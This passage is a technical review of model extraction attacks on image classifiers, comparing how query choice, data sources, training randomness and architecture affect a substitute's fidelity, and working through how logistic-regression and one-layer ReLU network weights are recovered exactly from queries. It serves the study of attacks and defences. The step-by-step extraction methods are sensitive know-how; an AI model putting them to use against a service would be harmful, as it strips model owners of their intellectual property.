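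MixMatch led on both scores, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the queries. Dziedzic and colleagues got 65.7% accuracy by training on 9,000 random CIFAR-10 images, while Jagielski and colleagues got 86.51% from 4,000 without using unlabelled images. Differences in training must explain much of that gap. Dziedzic and colleagues also tried choosing the MixMatch queries by active learning, which selects the most informative inputs to label, and found a negligible effect on accuracy.

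The generated SVHN queries are the best evidence here that searching for disagreement can lead a substitute to copy the victim's errors. The substitute trained on them was 1.9 points less accurate than the MixMatch copy, but its fidelity was only 0.2 points lower. Its fidelity exceeded its accuracy by 1.9 points, so it repeated the victim's errors on at least 1.9% of test images, or half of the victim's errors. For the MixMatch copy the difference was 0.2 points, so it may have copied far fewer. But the generator attack used 250 times as many queries and saw the victim's logits, while MixMatch used only labels, so the choice of images may not be the main cause. On CIFAR-10, the generated queries gave no similar advantage.

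Oliynyk and colleagues tested query selection under more even conditions. They compared random queries with three strategies: choosing images near the substitute's decision boundary, querying altered images alongside ordinary ones, and doing both. They drew the queries from CIFAR-10's training images, CINIC-10 (a separate collection of photographs in the same ten classes), or artificial images. The table shows ResNet-18 copies of the ResNet-34 victim that was trained from scratch and had an accuracy of 93.61%. Each cell gives the copy's accuracy, then its fidelity.

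| Source of images | Queries | Random | Selected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 92.01% / 91.01% | 93.05% / 91.93% | 1.04 / 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 93.35% / 92.40% | 94.61% / 92.89% | 1.26 / 0.49 |
| CINIC-10 | 10,000 | 84.83% / 84.69% | 85.85% / 85.95% | 1.02 / 1.26 |
| CINIC-10 | 20,000 | 87.32% / 87.52% | 88.21% / 88.69% | 0.89 / 1.17 |
| Artificial | 10,000 | 73.72% / 73.40% | 78.51% / 78.55% | 4.79 / 5.15 |
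| Artificial | 20,000 | 76.31% / 76.19% | 78.91% / 78.79% | 2.60 / 2.60 |

Selection helped most with artificial images, where it raised accuracy and fidelity almost equally. In all 42 comparisons that Oliynyk and colleagues published for these images, across three victims, the changes in the two scores differed by at most about half a point. The substitutes were at most about 80% accurate, far below the victims. Selection helped them learn correct answers faster, without making them especially likely to copy the victim's errors.

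Selecting queries sometimes made results worse when the budget was small. Active learning with 1,000 artificial images lowered fidelity to the SimpleNet victim by 1.77 points, but with 10,000 it raised fidelity by 3.28 points. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that the substitute has learned too little at first to rank the images well.

The CIFAR-10 results come closer to a conflict between accuracy and fidelity. With 20,000 queries, selection raised accuracy by 1.26 points but fidelity by only 0.49. Even without selection, the copy was almost as accurate as the victim, and the victim also misclassified nearly half of the images that the copy got wrong. With CINIC-10, fidelity rose more than accuracy, but the difference was less than a third of a point and could be due to chance.

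### Training images, related images and generated images

The source of the images mattered more than the selection strategy. Oliynyk and colleagues made their artificial images with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, using prompts such as "cat photo" and "green frog photo". They gave the program the names of the classes and some subtypes, such as "swan", but no images from the victim's training set.

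The next table shows ResNet-34 copies of the SimpleNet victim, all trained on randomly chosen queries. It includes copies made with smaller CIFAR-10 budgets so that readers can compare copies of similar accuracy. The last two columns give shares of all CIFAR-10 test images.

| Queries | Accuracy | Fidelity | Corrected errors | Copied errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 from CIFAR-10 | 96.29% | 91.95% | 5.94% | 1.60% |
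| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 88.37% | 86.26% | 4.44% | 2.33% |
| 45,000 from CINIC-10 | 88.73% | 88.49% | 3.56% | 3.32% |
| 1,000 from CIFAR-10 | 81.70% | 80.01% | 3.98% | 2.29% |
| 45,000 artificial | 81.03% | 80.88% | 3.20% | 3.05% |

At equal budgets, CIFAR-10 images gave the highest accuracy and fidelity, but the copy made from CINIC-10 repeated twice as many of the victim's errors as the CIFAR-10 copy. The CINIC-10 copy's lower accuracy explains only part of this difference. The copy made from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images was about as accurate as the CINIC-10 copy but repeated 233 errors, compared with 332. Artificial images also led to more repeated errors than 1,000 CIFAR-10 images did, at similar accuracy.

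The victim's labels are a likely explanation. The victim had trained on the CIFAR-10 images and probably labelled nearly all of them correctly, but it made many mistakes on CINIC-10. When Oliynyk and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 copy on CINIC-10 images kept out of its training, it had 76.02% fidelity and 67.24% accuracy, so it must have repeated the victim's errors on at least 8.78% of those images. The labels for the copy's training images probably contained similar errors, so the copy could learn to make the same kinds of mistakes as the victim.

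The pattern also held for the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch, but not for the pretrained one. The pretrained victim made only 286 test errors, and the ResNet-34 copy made from CINIC-10 repeated slightly fewer of them than CIFAR-10 copies of similar accuracy did. An attacker looking for the victim's faults may still do better with related images than with the victim's training data, even if overall fidelity is lower.

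Stanton and colleagues tested the value of fresh images more directly. They split CIFAR-100's training set in half and trained teachers, each a group of networks, on one half. They then distilled one student on the same half, a second on the unused half, and a third on both, using only the teacher's labels. The student that reused the teacher's images was more accurate, while the one trained on fresh images was more faithful. A likely reason for the greater fidelity is again that the teacher's labels for fresh images contain more of its mistakes. The student trained on both halves had both advantages, but even the best agreement with the teacher was only about 85%.

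The source of the query images can also mislead an attacker about the quality of a copy. An attacker without the victim's data has to estimate fidelity on images from the same collection as the queries. For ResNet-18 copies of the SimpleNet victim, made with 45,000 queries, this estimate was 90.80% with artificial images, but true fidelity on CIFAR-10's test set was 78.78%. With CINIC-10 images, the estimate was 76.02% and true fidelity was 87.83%. The attacker would have ranked the two copies in the wrong order, because the artificial images were easier than the test set and the CINIC-10 images were harder.

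### When more data copy the mistakes

A student can learn even a poor teacher's errors if it has enough suitable data. Stanton and colleagues trained a LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on only 200 MNIST digits, and it reached 84% to 86% test accuracy. They then distilled it into an identical network using all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 more from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test digits, and its accuracy matched the teacher's to within the variation between trials.

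If the teacher was 85% accurate, 99% agreement means that the student gave the same wrong label on at least 14% of the test digits, and so copied at least 93% of the teacher's errors. The conditions were unusually favourable. The teacher had trained on almost none of the images it labelled for the student, so its labels probably contained many examples of each kind of mistake. The student also had the same small architecture, so it could compute the same function.

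More data don't help if they are too far from the images that matter. Stanton and colleagues added random noise to the distillation set for CIFAR-100 in one experiment and photographs of house numbers from SVHN in another. Both additions lowered fidelity and accuracy. Such inputs make training harder and may reveal little about the teacher's answers to ordinary photographs, even though a student that matches its teacher on more inputs has, in principle, fewer ways to differ elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a randomly generated image has a 0.00001% chance of resembling the inputs that a CIFAR-10 classifier is built for.

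Changes that kept the images closer to real photographs worked only slightly better. With a teacher made of five networks, shifting and mirroring the CIFAR-100 images gave 84.5% agreement. Blending pairs of images and using the teacher to label each blend raised this to about 86%.

In the self-distillation experiment where Stanton and colleagues raised fidelity at the cost of accuracy, the extra images came from a generator trained on CIFAR-100. Even with 50,000 of these images, the student agreed with its teacher on less than 80% of test images, and it did not match every one of the teacher's labels on the images used for distillation.

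## Why training stops short of a faithful copy

Attackers who train a substitute rarely get one that agrees with the victim on every input, even with soft labels and well-chosen queries. Part of the difference comes from chance, because two training runs on the same answers can produce different copies. Training can also fail to find weights that reproduce the victim's answers, even when such weights exist. A substitute with a different architecture or pretraining tends to make mistakes the victim doesn't make.

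### Chance in the training

A training program picks random starting weights and processes the images in random order. Graphics processors introduce more randomness because they don't always add numbers in the same order, and with rounding, the result depends on the order. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding 0.4 again gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Over thousands of training steps, these small differences can lead to different weights.

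Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They gave the attacker every detail of the victim's training, including the images, and trained 90 copies. Some copies shared the victim's starting weights, its order of images, or both. The processor's rounding varied in every run. They measured agreement on the test images, on test images altered by the fast gradient sign method to fool the victim, and on images of random pixels.

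| What the copies shared with the victim | Test images | Altered images | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and image order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Image order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Sharing both the starting weights and the image order raised agreement on the test images by only 0.3 points, and sharing just one of them didn't help. Agreement was far lower on the altered images, which matter most to an attacker who wants to fool the victim.

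Models for this task were about 90% accurate. If the pattern Jiang and colleagues found on other image sets also holds here, two separately trained networks of that accuracy would agree on about 90% of test images without any copying. An attacker with complete knowledge of the training would then have gained only three or four percentage points of agreement.

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set can't exceed about 93.4% fidelity. But they describe their figures as agreement between repeated copies in one place and as fidelity to the victim in another. If the figures are agreement between copies, two copies could still average up to 96.7% fidelity, because at most one of them can match the victim on each of the 6.6% of images where they disagree. If the figures are fidelity to the victim, chance may not be the only cause of the shortfall,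 because a victim normally learns from true labels, while its copies learn from the victim's answers.

The copies differed mainly on unusual images. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images by how typical each was of its class, using several measures, and counted how many of the 90 copies gave each image the victim's label. On every measure, more copies matched the victim on typical images. By the two best measures, nearly all the copies matched it on roughly the more typical half of the test set. One of these measures is how much an image must change before a classifier relabels it. A small shift in a copy's decision boundary can change the label of a garment that looks partly like a shirt and partly like a coat, but it won't change the label of a clear picture of trousers.

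This fits the view of Oliynyk and colleagues that chance mainly affects whether substitutes copy the victim's mistakes, since these are often on atypical images. But they inferred this from the low share of errors that substitutes copied, without comparing repeated runs.

### Networks that ordinary training can't copy

Theory sets a much stricter limit for one kind of victim, an untrained network with random weights. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) studies such networks with $n$ inputs, each either +1 or −1, and $h$ layers. Each unit outputs only the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs.

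Each layer makes similar inputs less similar. For two lists of +1s and −1s, let the similarity $c$ be the share of entries that match minus the share that differ. After one random layer, the expected similarity is

$$\mu(c) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(c)$$

Two inputs that match in 95% of their entries have a similarity of 0.9. With wide layers, the similarity falls to about 0.71 after one layer, and then to 0.51, 0.34, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.09. After six layers, the two resulting lists match in only about 55% of their entries, little more than two unrelated lists would. So in a deep enough network, knowing the answer for one input helps very little in predicting the answer for a similar one.

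The proof covers learners that use only noisy averages. In the standard definition, given in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022), a learner queries how often some property holds across the labelled data and gets an answer correct to within a tolerance $\tau$. Averaging roughly $1/\tau^2$ examples is enough to get such an answer, or about 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.01. Gradient descent fits this description because each step follows an average over a batch of examples.

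Das and colleagues show that the correlation between a random network's answers and any fixed guess about them shrinks exponentially with depth. Each tenfold drop in the correlation means a learner needs about 100 times as many examples to detect it. Once depth grows faster than the logarithm of the number of inputs, no learner that relies on detecting such correlations is efficient. Das and colleagues proved this for units that output a sign, and *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to a broader class of units.

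The theorem doesn't apply to the classifiers that attackers usually want. A trained classifier usually gives similar photographs the same label, so its answer to one is a good predictor of its answer to another. In Das and colleagues' experiments, training could copy even random networks if they were shallow, but did much worse as depth increased. The theorem therefore rules out a training method that copies every possible victim efficiently, but doesn't limit how faithfully an attacker can copy a trained one. It also doesn't cover attacks that compare individual exact answers, such as equation solving.

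### When training misses a known solution

In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could match the teacher exactly by having the same weights. If the student still disagrees with the teacher on the images it is training on, training has failed to find a matching solution even though one exists.

Stanton and colleagues tested how closely a student network could copy its teacher, using ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-100. They first replaced batch normalisation, a component that can make two networks with identical weights answer differently. They then trained the student on the teacher's soft labels for randomly cropped and mirrored training images. The student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of these images after 300 epochs, or passes through the training set, and on 83.3% after 5,000. The longer run also left out the usual penalty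 on large weights, so the extra passes may not explain the whole gain.

More training was unlikely to close the gap. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 epochs added only about 2 points. At that rate, the remaining 16.7 points would take over 30,000 more epochs, while typical training lasts 100 to 500 epochs. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, gave lower agreement.

The starting weights made a far larger difference. Stanton and colleagues mixed the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$ with random weights $\theta_r$:

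$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, the trained student still disagreed with the teacher on many images. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. One can picture the loss as a landscape with many valleys, in which training always moves downhill. The teacher's weights lie at the bottom of one valley, and a student that starts in another settles at a higher point. The starting point moves into the teacher's valley when the teacher's share of the starting weights reaches somewhere between 25% and 37.5%.

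An attacker can't use this method directly, because it requires the weights that the attack is supposed to reveal. Starting students from the teacher's initial weights didn't help. Over ten trials, these students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from fresh random weights. Sharing only the victim's starting weights also brought no benefit in the Fashion-MNIST experiment.

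Stanton and colleagues call optimisation the root cause of low fidelity, but some of their other results also point to missing information. When the distillation images were only cropped and mirrored, a larger network, ResNet-56, could match its teacher on almost all of them, but it still agreed with the teacher on less than 80% of test images. The teacher's answers on the distillation images didn't determine how the student would classify other images.

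Adding more varied images improved the student's agreement with its teacher on test images but made the teacher harder to match on the distillation set. The 50,000 artificial images that raised test agreement lowered agreement on the distillation set to 95%. With rotation, vertical flips and colour changes combined, a student matched its teacher on only 60% of the images used for distillation. Yet with a five-network teacher, this combination produced better test agreement than some gentler changes that were easier to fit. An attacker faces the same trade-off, since varied queries reveal more about the victim model but make its answers harder to reproduce.

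### Different networks, different mistakes

The ResNet-34 substitute for the SimpleNet victim was more accurate than the SimpleNet substitute but copied fewer of the victim's errors. Other experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues show how much this depends on the match between substitute and victim. Each cell below gives a substitute's accuracy, then the share of the victim's errors that it copied. All the substitutes learned from the victim's hard labels for 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.

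| Victim | SimpleNet substitute, from scratch | ResNet-18 substitute, pretrained | ResNet-34 substitute, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | 90.27% / 43.6% | 95.28% / 22.7% | 96.29% / 19.4% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 90.45% / 48.0% | 95.29% / 29.9% | 96.67% / 21.1% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 90.12% / 43.7% | 95.39% / 43.7% | 96.49% / 51.4% |

Against the two victims trained from scratch, the more accurate substitutes copied a smaller share of the errors, even when the architectures matched. The pretrained ResNet-34 copied only 21.1% of the errors of a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, while the much smaller SimpleNet copied 48.0%. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained to recognize many animals and vehicles, which may help it give the right answer where training on the victim's labels alone would have led to a wrong one.

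When the victim was also pretrained, the ResNet-34 substitute reproduced more than half of the victim's errors. This supports Oliynyk and colleagues' advice to train the substitute in the same way as the victim. But many of that victim's few errors may be on images that any pretrained network is likely to misclassify, so the substitute could have made the same errors without copying them. The experiment also can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining on the attacker's side, because both ResNet substitutes were pretrained and the SimpleNet was not.

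The SimpleNet substitute copied about the same share of the pretrained victim's errors as of the SimpleNet victim's. The table therefore gives little support to Oliynyk and colleagues' interpretation that the substitute's low fidelity to the pretrained victim means it captured that victim's mistakes less well. The substitute did miss more of the pretrained victim's correct answers, on 8.06% of test images, compared with 4.74% for the SimpleNet victim and 5.27% for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. Its accuracy stayed at about 90% whichever victim it copied, so it failed to match more of the correct answers from the pretrained victim, which was the most accurate.

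Using the target's architecture doesn't always give the highest overall fidelity either. With 1,000 queries to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a ResNet-18 substitute reached 82.50% fidelity, while a ResNet-34 substitute reached only 78.74%. With 45,000 queries, their fidelity was almost equal. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an architecture that suits the amount and difficulty of the attacker's data.

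### Learning the model instead of the task

Xiao and colleagues argue that attackers get low fidelity because they use training methods designed for accuracy. They call this "learning-a-task" and say the goal should be "learning-a-model". They report that ActiveThief reached only 94.25% fidelity on CIFAR images even when they gave it the victim's architecture, starting weights, training images and optimiser settings.

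Their own procedure, MEBooster, begins by estimating some of the victim's weights. The simplest version uses inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. For such inputs, a result called Stein's lemma links the victim's output $F$ to its average slope:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(x)\,x] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_x F(x)]$$

If the victim computed $3x_1 - x_2$, multiplying each output by $x_1$ and averaging would give about 3, and doing the same with $x_2$ would give about −1. In a deep network, the input affects the output only through the first layer, so the average slope is a mixture of that layer's weight vectors. A second algorithm then separates the mixture into the individual vectors, assuming that most of their entries are close to zero. For image classifiers, Xiao and colleagues query the victim with images that are blank except for small patches in the corners. Each patch is the size of one of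 the victim's filters, the small grids of weights it slides across an image.

The estimates are rough. For the Fashion-MNIST victim, they were about 16% closer to the true first-layer weights than random vectors were, and for the CIFAR-10 victim, only about 6%. To make better use of them, MEBooster gives the substitute five times as many units per layer as the victim. The extra units make it more likely that some start close to the victim's units, and theory suggests that gradient descent can then align them.

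The last step is to train the substitute again on all the queries. Attacks that generate queries as they go tend to stop using the early ones and may move on before the substitute has fully learned the current batch. The extra training gives every query equal weight and needs no further outputs from the victim model.

Xiao and colleagues added these steps to ActiveThief and to two attacks that generate their own images, DFME and MAZE. The Fashion-MNIST victim was 89.88% accurate. Each cell gives the substitute's accuracy, then its fidelity.

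| Training | DFME | MAZE | ActiveThief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.68% / 58.63% | 70.21% / 71.47% | 75.37% / 78.07% |
| Estimated starting weights only | 73.70% / 76.42% | 75.65% / 78.02% | 76.08% / 78.84% |
| Wider layers only | 87.75% / 92.66% | 87.69% / 92.53% | 81.12% / 84.50% |
| Both | 88.33% / 93.79% | 88.21% / 93.70% | 80.91% / 84.38% |
| Both, plus final training | 88.44% / 94.32% | 89.50% / 96.50% | 82.80% / 86.28% |

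With the full procedure, the MAZE substitute's fidelity was 7 points higher than its accuracy. It therefore gave the same wrong label as the victim on at least 7% of test images, or about 69% of the victim's errors. Under ordinary training the gap was only 1.26 points, so the full procedure improved the substitute's accuracy but raised its fidelity more.

Most of the improvement came from the wider layers. Estimated starting weights helped DFME a good deal on their own, but added only about a point once the layers were wide. Extra size alone doesn't explain the benefit. In a CIFAR-10 test with DFME, Xiao and colleagues compared three substitutes of similar memory size. One with triple-width layers reached 97.83% fidelity, a group of three ordinary networks reached 92.15%, and a deeper network reached 82.80%. Stanton and colleagues had found that larger students were hardly more faithful,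 but their experiments used far fewer labelled images. Width may help mainly when the attacker has enough answers to benefit from it.

Better training can't make up for too few or unsuitable queries. ActiveThief drew on a pool of only 100,000 images of handwritten characters for its Fashion-MNIST attack, and its substitute's fidelity stayed below 87% even with the full procedure. DFME and MAZE sent the Fashion-MNIST victim 10 million queries, about 167 for every image in its training set, and sent the CIFAR-10 victim 50 million. At the $0.50 per 1,000 queries that Google charged in 2016, these budgets would cost $5,000 and $25,000.

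The improved copies also matched the victim more closely on inputs other than the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, 18.64% of the adversarial examples made with the ordinary DFME substitute transferred to the victim, compared with 96.99% for the improved one. For ActiveThief the rate rose from 24.09% to 52.30%.

Knowing the victim's architecture mattered in some cases. When Xiao and colleagues trained a different small network to copy the Fashion-MNIST victim, the fidelity of the full MAZE attack fell from 96.50% to 87.41%. On CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-24 substitute instead of the victim's ResNet-18 design lowered DFME's fidelity only from 98.99% to 98.82%, but the two designs belong to the same family.

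A victim's owner can also make training harder for the attacker. Xiao and colleagues trained victims with an added loss term that favours large weights, because earlier theory had linked large weights to networks that are hard to recover by training. On Fashion-MNIST, the defence lowered the victim's accuracy by 1.48 points. It reduced the fidelity of the full DFME attack from 94.32% to 29.51%, and of ActiveThief from 86.28% to 72.89%. On CIFAR-10, DFME still reached 88.05% fidelity despite the defence.

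### Matching slopes as well as answers

Some services explain their answers by showing which pixels influenced them most. The simplest explanation of this kind is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input, which shows how a small change in each pixel would change the answer. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, trained substitutes to match these gradients. In the version that Jagielski and colleagues describe, the substitute's probabilities $p$ have to match both the victim's probabilities $q$ and their gradients:

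$$\sum_i H\big(q(x_i),p(x_i)\big) + \alpha\,\big\|\nabla_x q(x_i)-\nabla_x p(x_i)\big\|^2$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the importance of the gradients. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient at any input is $w$, so a single gradient reveals the whole model. For a deep network, a gradient shows how the victim behaves near the query, which a label alone does not.

Milli and colleagues found that gradients cut the queries needed to learn models of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by orders of magnitude. Oliynyk and colleagues estimate from the published results that 1,000 gradient queries produced a CIFAR-10 copy with about 88% accuracy from a victim model with about 90%. In preliminary tests on Fashion-MNIST, Jagielski and colleagues raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%.

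Few attackers can use the method as it stands, because most services don't return gradients. An attacker who receives precise scores can estimate a gradient by changing one pixel at a time, but that takes hundreds of extra queries even for a small image.

### Whether 93% or 94% is a limit

The ceilings suggested by two of the experiments above, about 93.4% for Fashion-MNIST and 94.25% for CIFAR, are not general limits on learning-based extraction. Jagielski and colleagues' gradient experiment started from 95% on Fashion-MNIST, above the figure they present as a ceiling for the same dataset. Their MixMatch copy of an SVHN classifier reached 97.61%, helped by a victim that made few errors. Xiao and colleagues reached 98.99% on CIFAR-10 against a much less accurate victim.

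The ceilings therefore depend on the combination of victim, queries and training method. They may still be a realistic guide for attackers with a few thousand queries, since the highest scores against inaccurate victims came from millions of queries or from unusually easy conditions, such as Stanton and colleagues' tiny digit classifier.

Chance remains a problem even for a better method. Many possible copies fit a finite set of answers, as the study of model multiplicity by Baltz and colleagues also found, and these copies are most likely to differ on inputs unlike any of the queries. Xiao and colleagues didn't test how often their improved copies agree with one another, so it is unclear whether the last 1% of disagreement on CIFAR-10 is random or consists of errors that recur in every training run. Repeating the Fashion-MNIST experiment with their procedure would help settle this. A more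 certain way to remove the effect of chance is to start from weights close to the victim's, for example by solving for one layer and training the rest.

### Victims that answer at random

If the victim gives varying answers to the same input, a substitute cannot be expected to agree with it 100% of the time. Suppose the victim labels a certain photograph "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. A substitute that always answers "cat" will agree with it 70% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. One that imitated the victim's randomness perfectly would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

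Moshruba and Parsa call the highest possible agreement the victim's output consistency. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the victim answers $c$ to the input $x$, then

$$\text{Output consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_c p_c(x_i)$$

They estimated it for their spiking neural networks by sending each input 25 times and measuring how often the victim gave its most common answer.

| Victim's task | Consistency on test images | Consistency on random pixels |
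|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 63.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.9% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.9% | 54.7% |

A fidelity of 80% would be mediocre against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier but close to perfect against this one. Moshruba and Parsa therefore divide agreement by output consistency. In one attack on the MNIST victims, the substitute agreed with the spiking network on 37.8% of random-pixel images and with an ordinary network on 60.0%. The correction raises the first figure to 59.5%, so the spiking network no longer looks harder to copy. Across 12 combinations of attack and dataset, the correction reduced the average difference between the two kinds of network on random pixels from 19.1 points to 3.9.

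Random answers also harm the copy by adding noise to its training labels, which the correction doesn't remove. On MNIST test images, the same attack produced a copy that agreed with the spiking network 90.3% of the time and one that agreed with the ordinary network 96.1% of the time, although the spiking network's own consistency on those images was 99.7%. Repeating the queries to get cleaner labels didn't close this gap. The substitute's architecture might explain the gap, since it matched the ordinary network's but not the spiking network's. However, no similar gap appeared on Fashion-MNIST, and Moshruba and Parsa don't determine the cause.

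## Solving for the victim's weights

An attacker who computes the victim's parameters, instead of training a substitute to imitate its outputs, avoids the errors caused by incomplete training and chance. With enough exact outputs, usually only one set of parameters fits, apart from changes that don't affect any output, such as rescaling a ReLU unit. But the attack needs far more precise outputs than training does, and researchers have made it work only on simple models and fairly small networks.

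### Logistic regression in three queries

Suppose the victim is a logistic regression with two inputs, weights $w=(2,-1)$ and constant $\beta=0.5$. The attacker knows the type of model but not these three values. Each returned probability again gives one linear equation, because its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal $w\cdot x+\beta$.

| Query | Log-odds equal | Exact probability | Its log-odds | Rounded probability | Its log-odds |
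|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $\beta$ | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| (1, 0) | $w_1+\beta$ | 0.924 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| (0, 1) | $w_2+\beta$ | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.41 |

With the exact probabilities, $\beta$ is 0.5, $w_1$ is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and $w_2$ is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so the copy is identical to the victim. Three queries are enough only if each gives an independent equation. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) do not determine $w_2$, because the second feature is always 0.

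Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions trained on several datasets in this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the victim on every input tested, and their probabilities differed from the victim's by less than one in a billion on average. The number of queries needed depends on how many input features the model has, not on how much data its owner trained it on.

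### What rounding does to the copy

If the service rounds its probabilities to one decimal, the same three queries give $w\approx(1.79,-0.81)$ and $\beta\approx0.41$. The victim's boundary between the classes is the line $x_2=2x_1+0.5$, and the copy's is $x_2=2.21x_1+0.5$. The lines cross at (0, 0.5) and the copy's is slightly steeper, so the models disagree on inputs in the narrow wedges between the lines. At (1, 2.6), for example, $w\cdot x+\beta$ is −0.10 for the victim and +0.09 for the copy.

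The tilt can only lower fidelity compared with an exact copy, because the models disagree on every input in the wedges. It can raise or lower accuracy. With two classes, one of the models must be right whenever they disagree. Suppose 4 of 100 test inputs fall in the wedges, so fidelity is 96%. The copy is two percentage points more accurate than the victim if it is right on three of the four, and two points less accurate if it is right on only one.

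Rounding distorts confident answers the most. Changing 0.622 to 0.6 shifts the log-odds by 0.09, while changing 0.924 to 0.9 shifts them by 0.30. A probability that rounds to 1.0 gives no usable equation, because its log-odds are infinite.

Services rarely round this coarsely. When Tramèr and colleagues wrote, BigML returned five decimal places and Amazon 16 significant digits. They tested rounding on softmax regressions, which extend logistic regression to several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the copies were still much better than those trained on labels alone.

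Even if the victim returns only a hard label, the attacker can find the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval. In the example, the victim's label changes between (0, 0) and (0, 1) and between (0, 0) and (−1, 0). Halving each interval ten times locates the crossings at (0, 0.5) and (−0.25, 0) to within about 0.001. The victim's boundary is the line through those two points.

This attack recovers the victim's labels but not its probabilities. Weights of (4, −2) with a constant of 1 have the same boundary but give more confident answers. Such a copy would be good enough to resell but not to test whether a record was in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues found that an attack of this kind, devised by Lowd and Meek, needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving.

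### Larger models and wrong guesses about the model

For models with several classes or a hidden layer, Tramèr and colleagues searched for parameters that reproduced the returned probabilities, which is close to ordinary training on soft labels. How reliably this recovers the victim's parameters depends on the model. For softmax regression with a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single lowest point, which gradient descent will reach. The loss for a network with a hidden layer can have many low points, so the search may end at parameters that don't match the victim's.

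They tried both kinds of victim on a task with five classes, predicting a person's race from census data. The network had 20 hidden units.

| Victim | Parameters | Queries | Fidelity on test data | Fidelity on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% |
| Softmax regression | 530 | 530 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Network | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
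| Network | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| Network | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

The regression needed one query per parameter for perfect agreement on the tested inputs. The network fell just short with five per parameter.

These attackers knew what type of model they were copying. When Tramèr and colleagues instead fitted a network with 1,000 hidden units to the softmax regression, they used ten times as many queries (5,300) and reached only 99.5% fidelity. The probabilities were off by about 0.01 on average, instead of less than one in ten million. The answers were far too few to determine the network's 111,005 parameters, so many different networks would have fitted them. An attacker who is unsure of the type can fit several candidates to the same stored answers and keep the one that best predicts other answers from the victim.

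### Recovering a network of ReLU units

Jagielski and colleagues found a way to compute the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer directly. Each output of such a network has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_i o_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+\beta_i)+\gamma$$

where $w_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the incoming weights and bias of hidden unit $i$, $o_i$ is its outgoing weight and $\gamma$ is a constant. A unit contributes only while its input is positive, so along any straight line through the input space the output is a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off.

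To find a bend, the attacker measures the slope at each end of a stretch of the line, using two closely spaced queries per end. The attacker then extends the two end segments until they meet, which is where a single bend would have to be. If the victim's output at that point matches the value where the segments meet, the bend is there. If not, the stretch contains more than one bend, and the attacker divides it and tries again.

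Next, the attacker compares the slopes on either side of the bend. Suppose the unit's input is $2x_1-x_2+1$ and its outgoing weight is 3. As $x_1$ increases past the bend, the unit switches on and adds 3 × 2 = 6 to the slope. As $x_2$ increases past it, the unit switches off and its contribution of −3 disappears, so the slope rises by 3. The other units contribute the same on both sides, so they cancel out when the slopes are subtracted. The changes of 6 and 3 show that the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 2 to 1.

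The attacker increases $x_1$ and $x_2$ together to find out whether their weights have the same sign. The slope would change by 9 if the signs matched and by 3 if they were opposite. Here it changes by 3, so the weights are proportional to either (2, −1) or (−2, 1). The attacker can choose their scale freely, then find the bias from the position of the bend, where the unit's input is zero.

The attacker can't tell from the slopes which side of the bend is the "on" side. To find out, the attacker uses the recovered weights to construct an input that puts every unit at its switching point, then raises one unit's input by 1 in one query and lowers it by 1 in another. Only the change that switches the unit on affects the output. This step requires the input to have more dimensions than there are hidden units, which is usually true for images. Once the hidden layer is known, the output is linear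 in the hidden units' values, and the attacker solves for the last layer much as in logistic regression.

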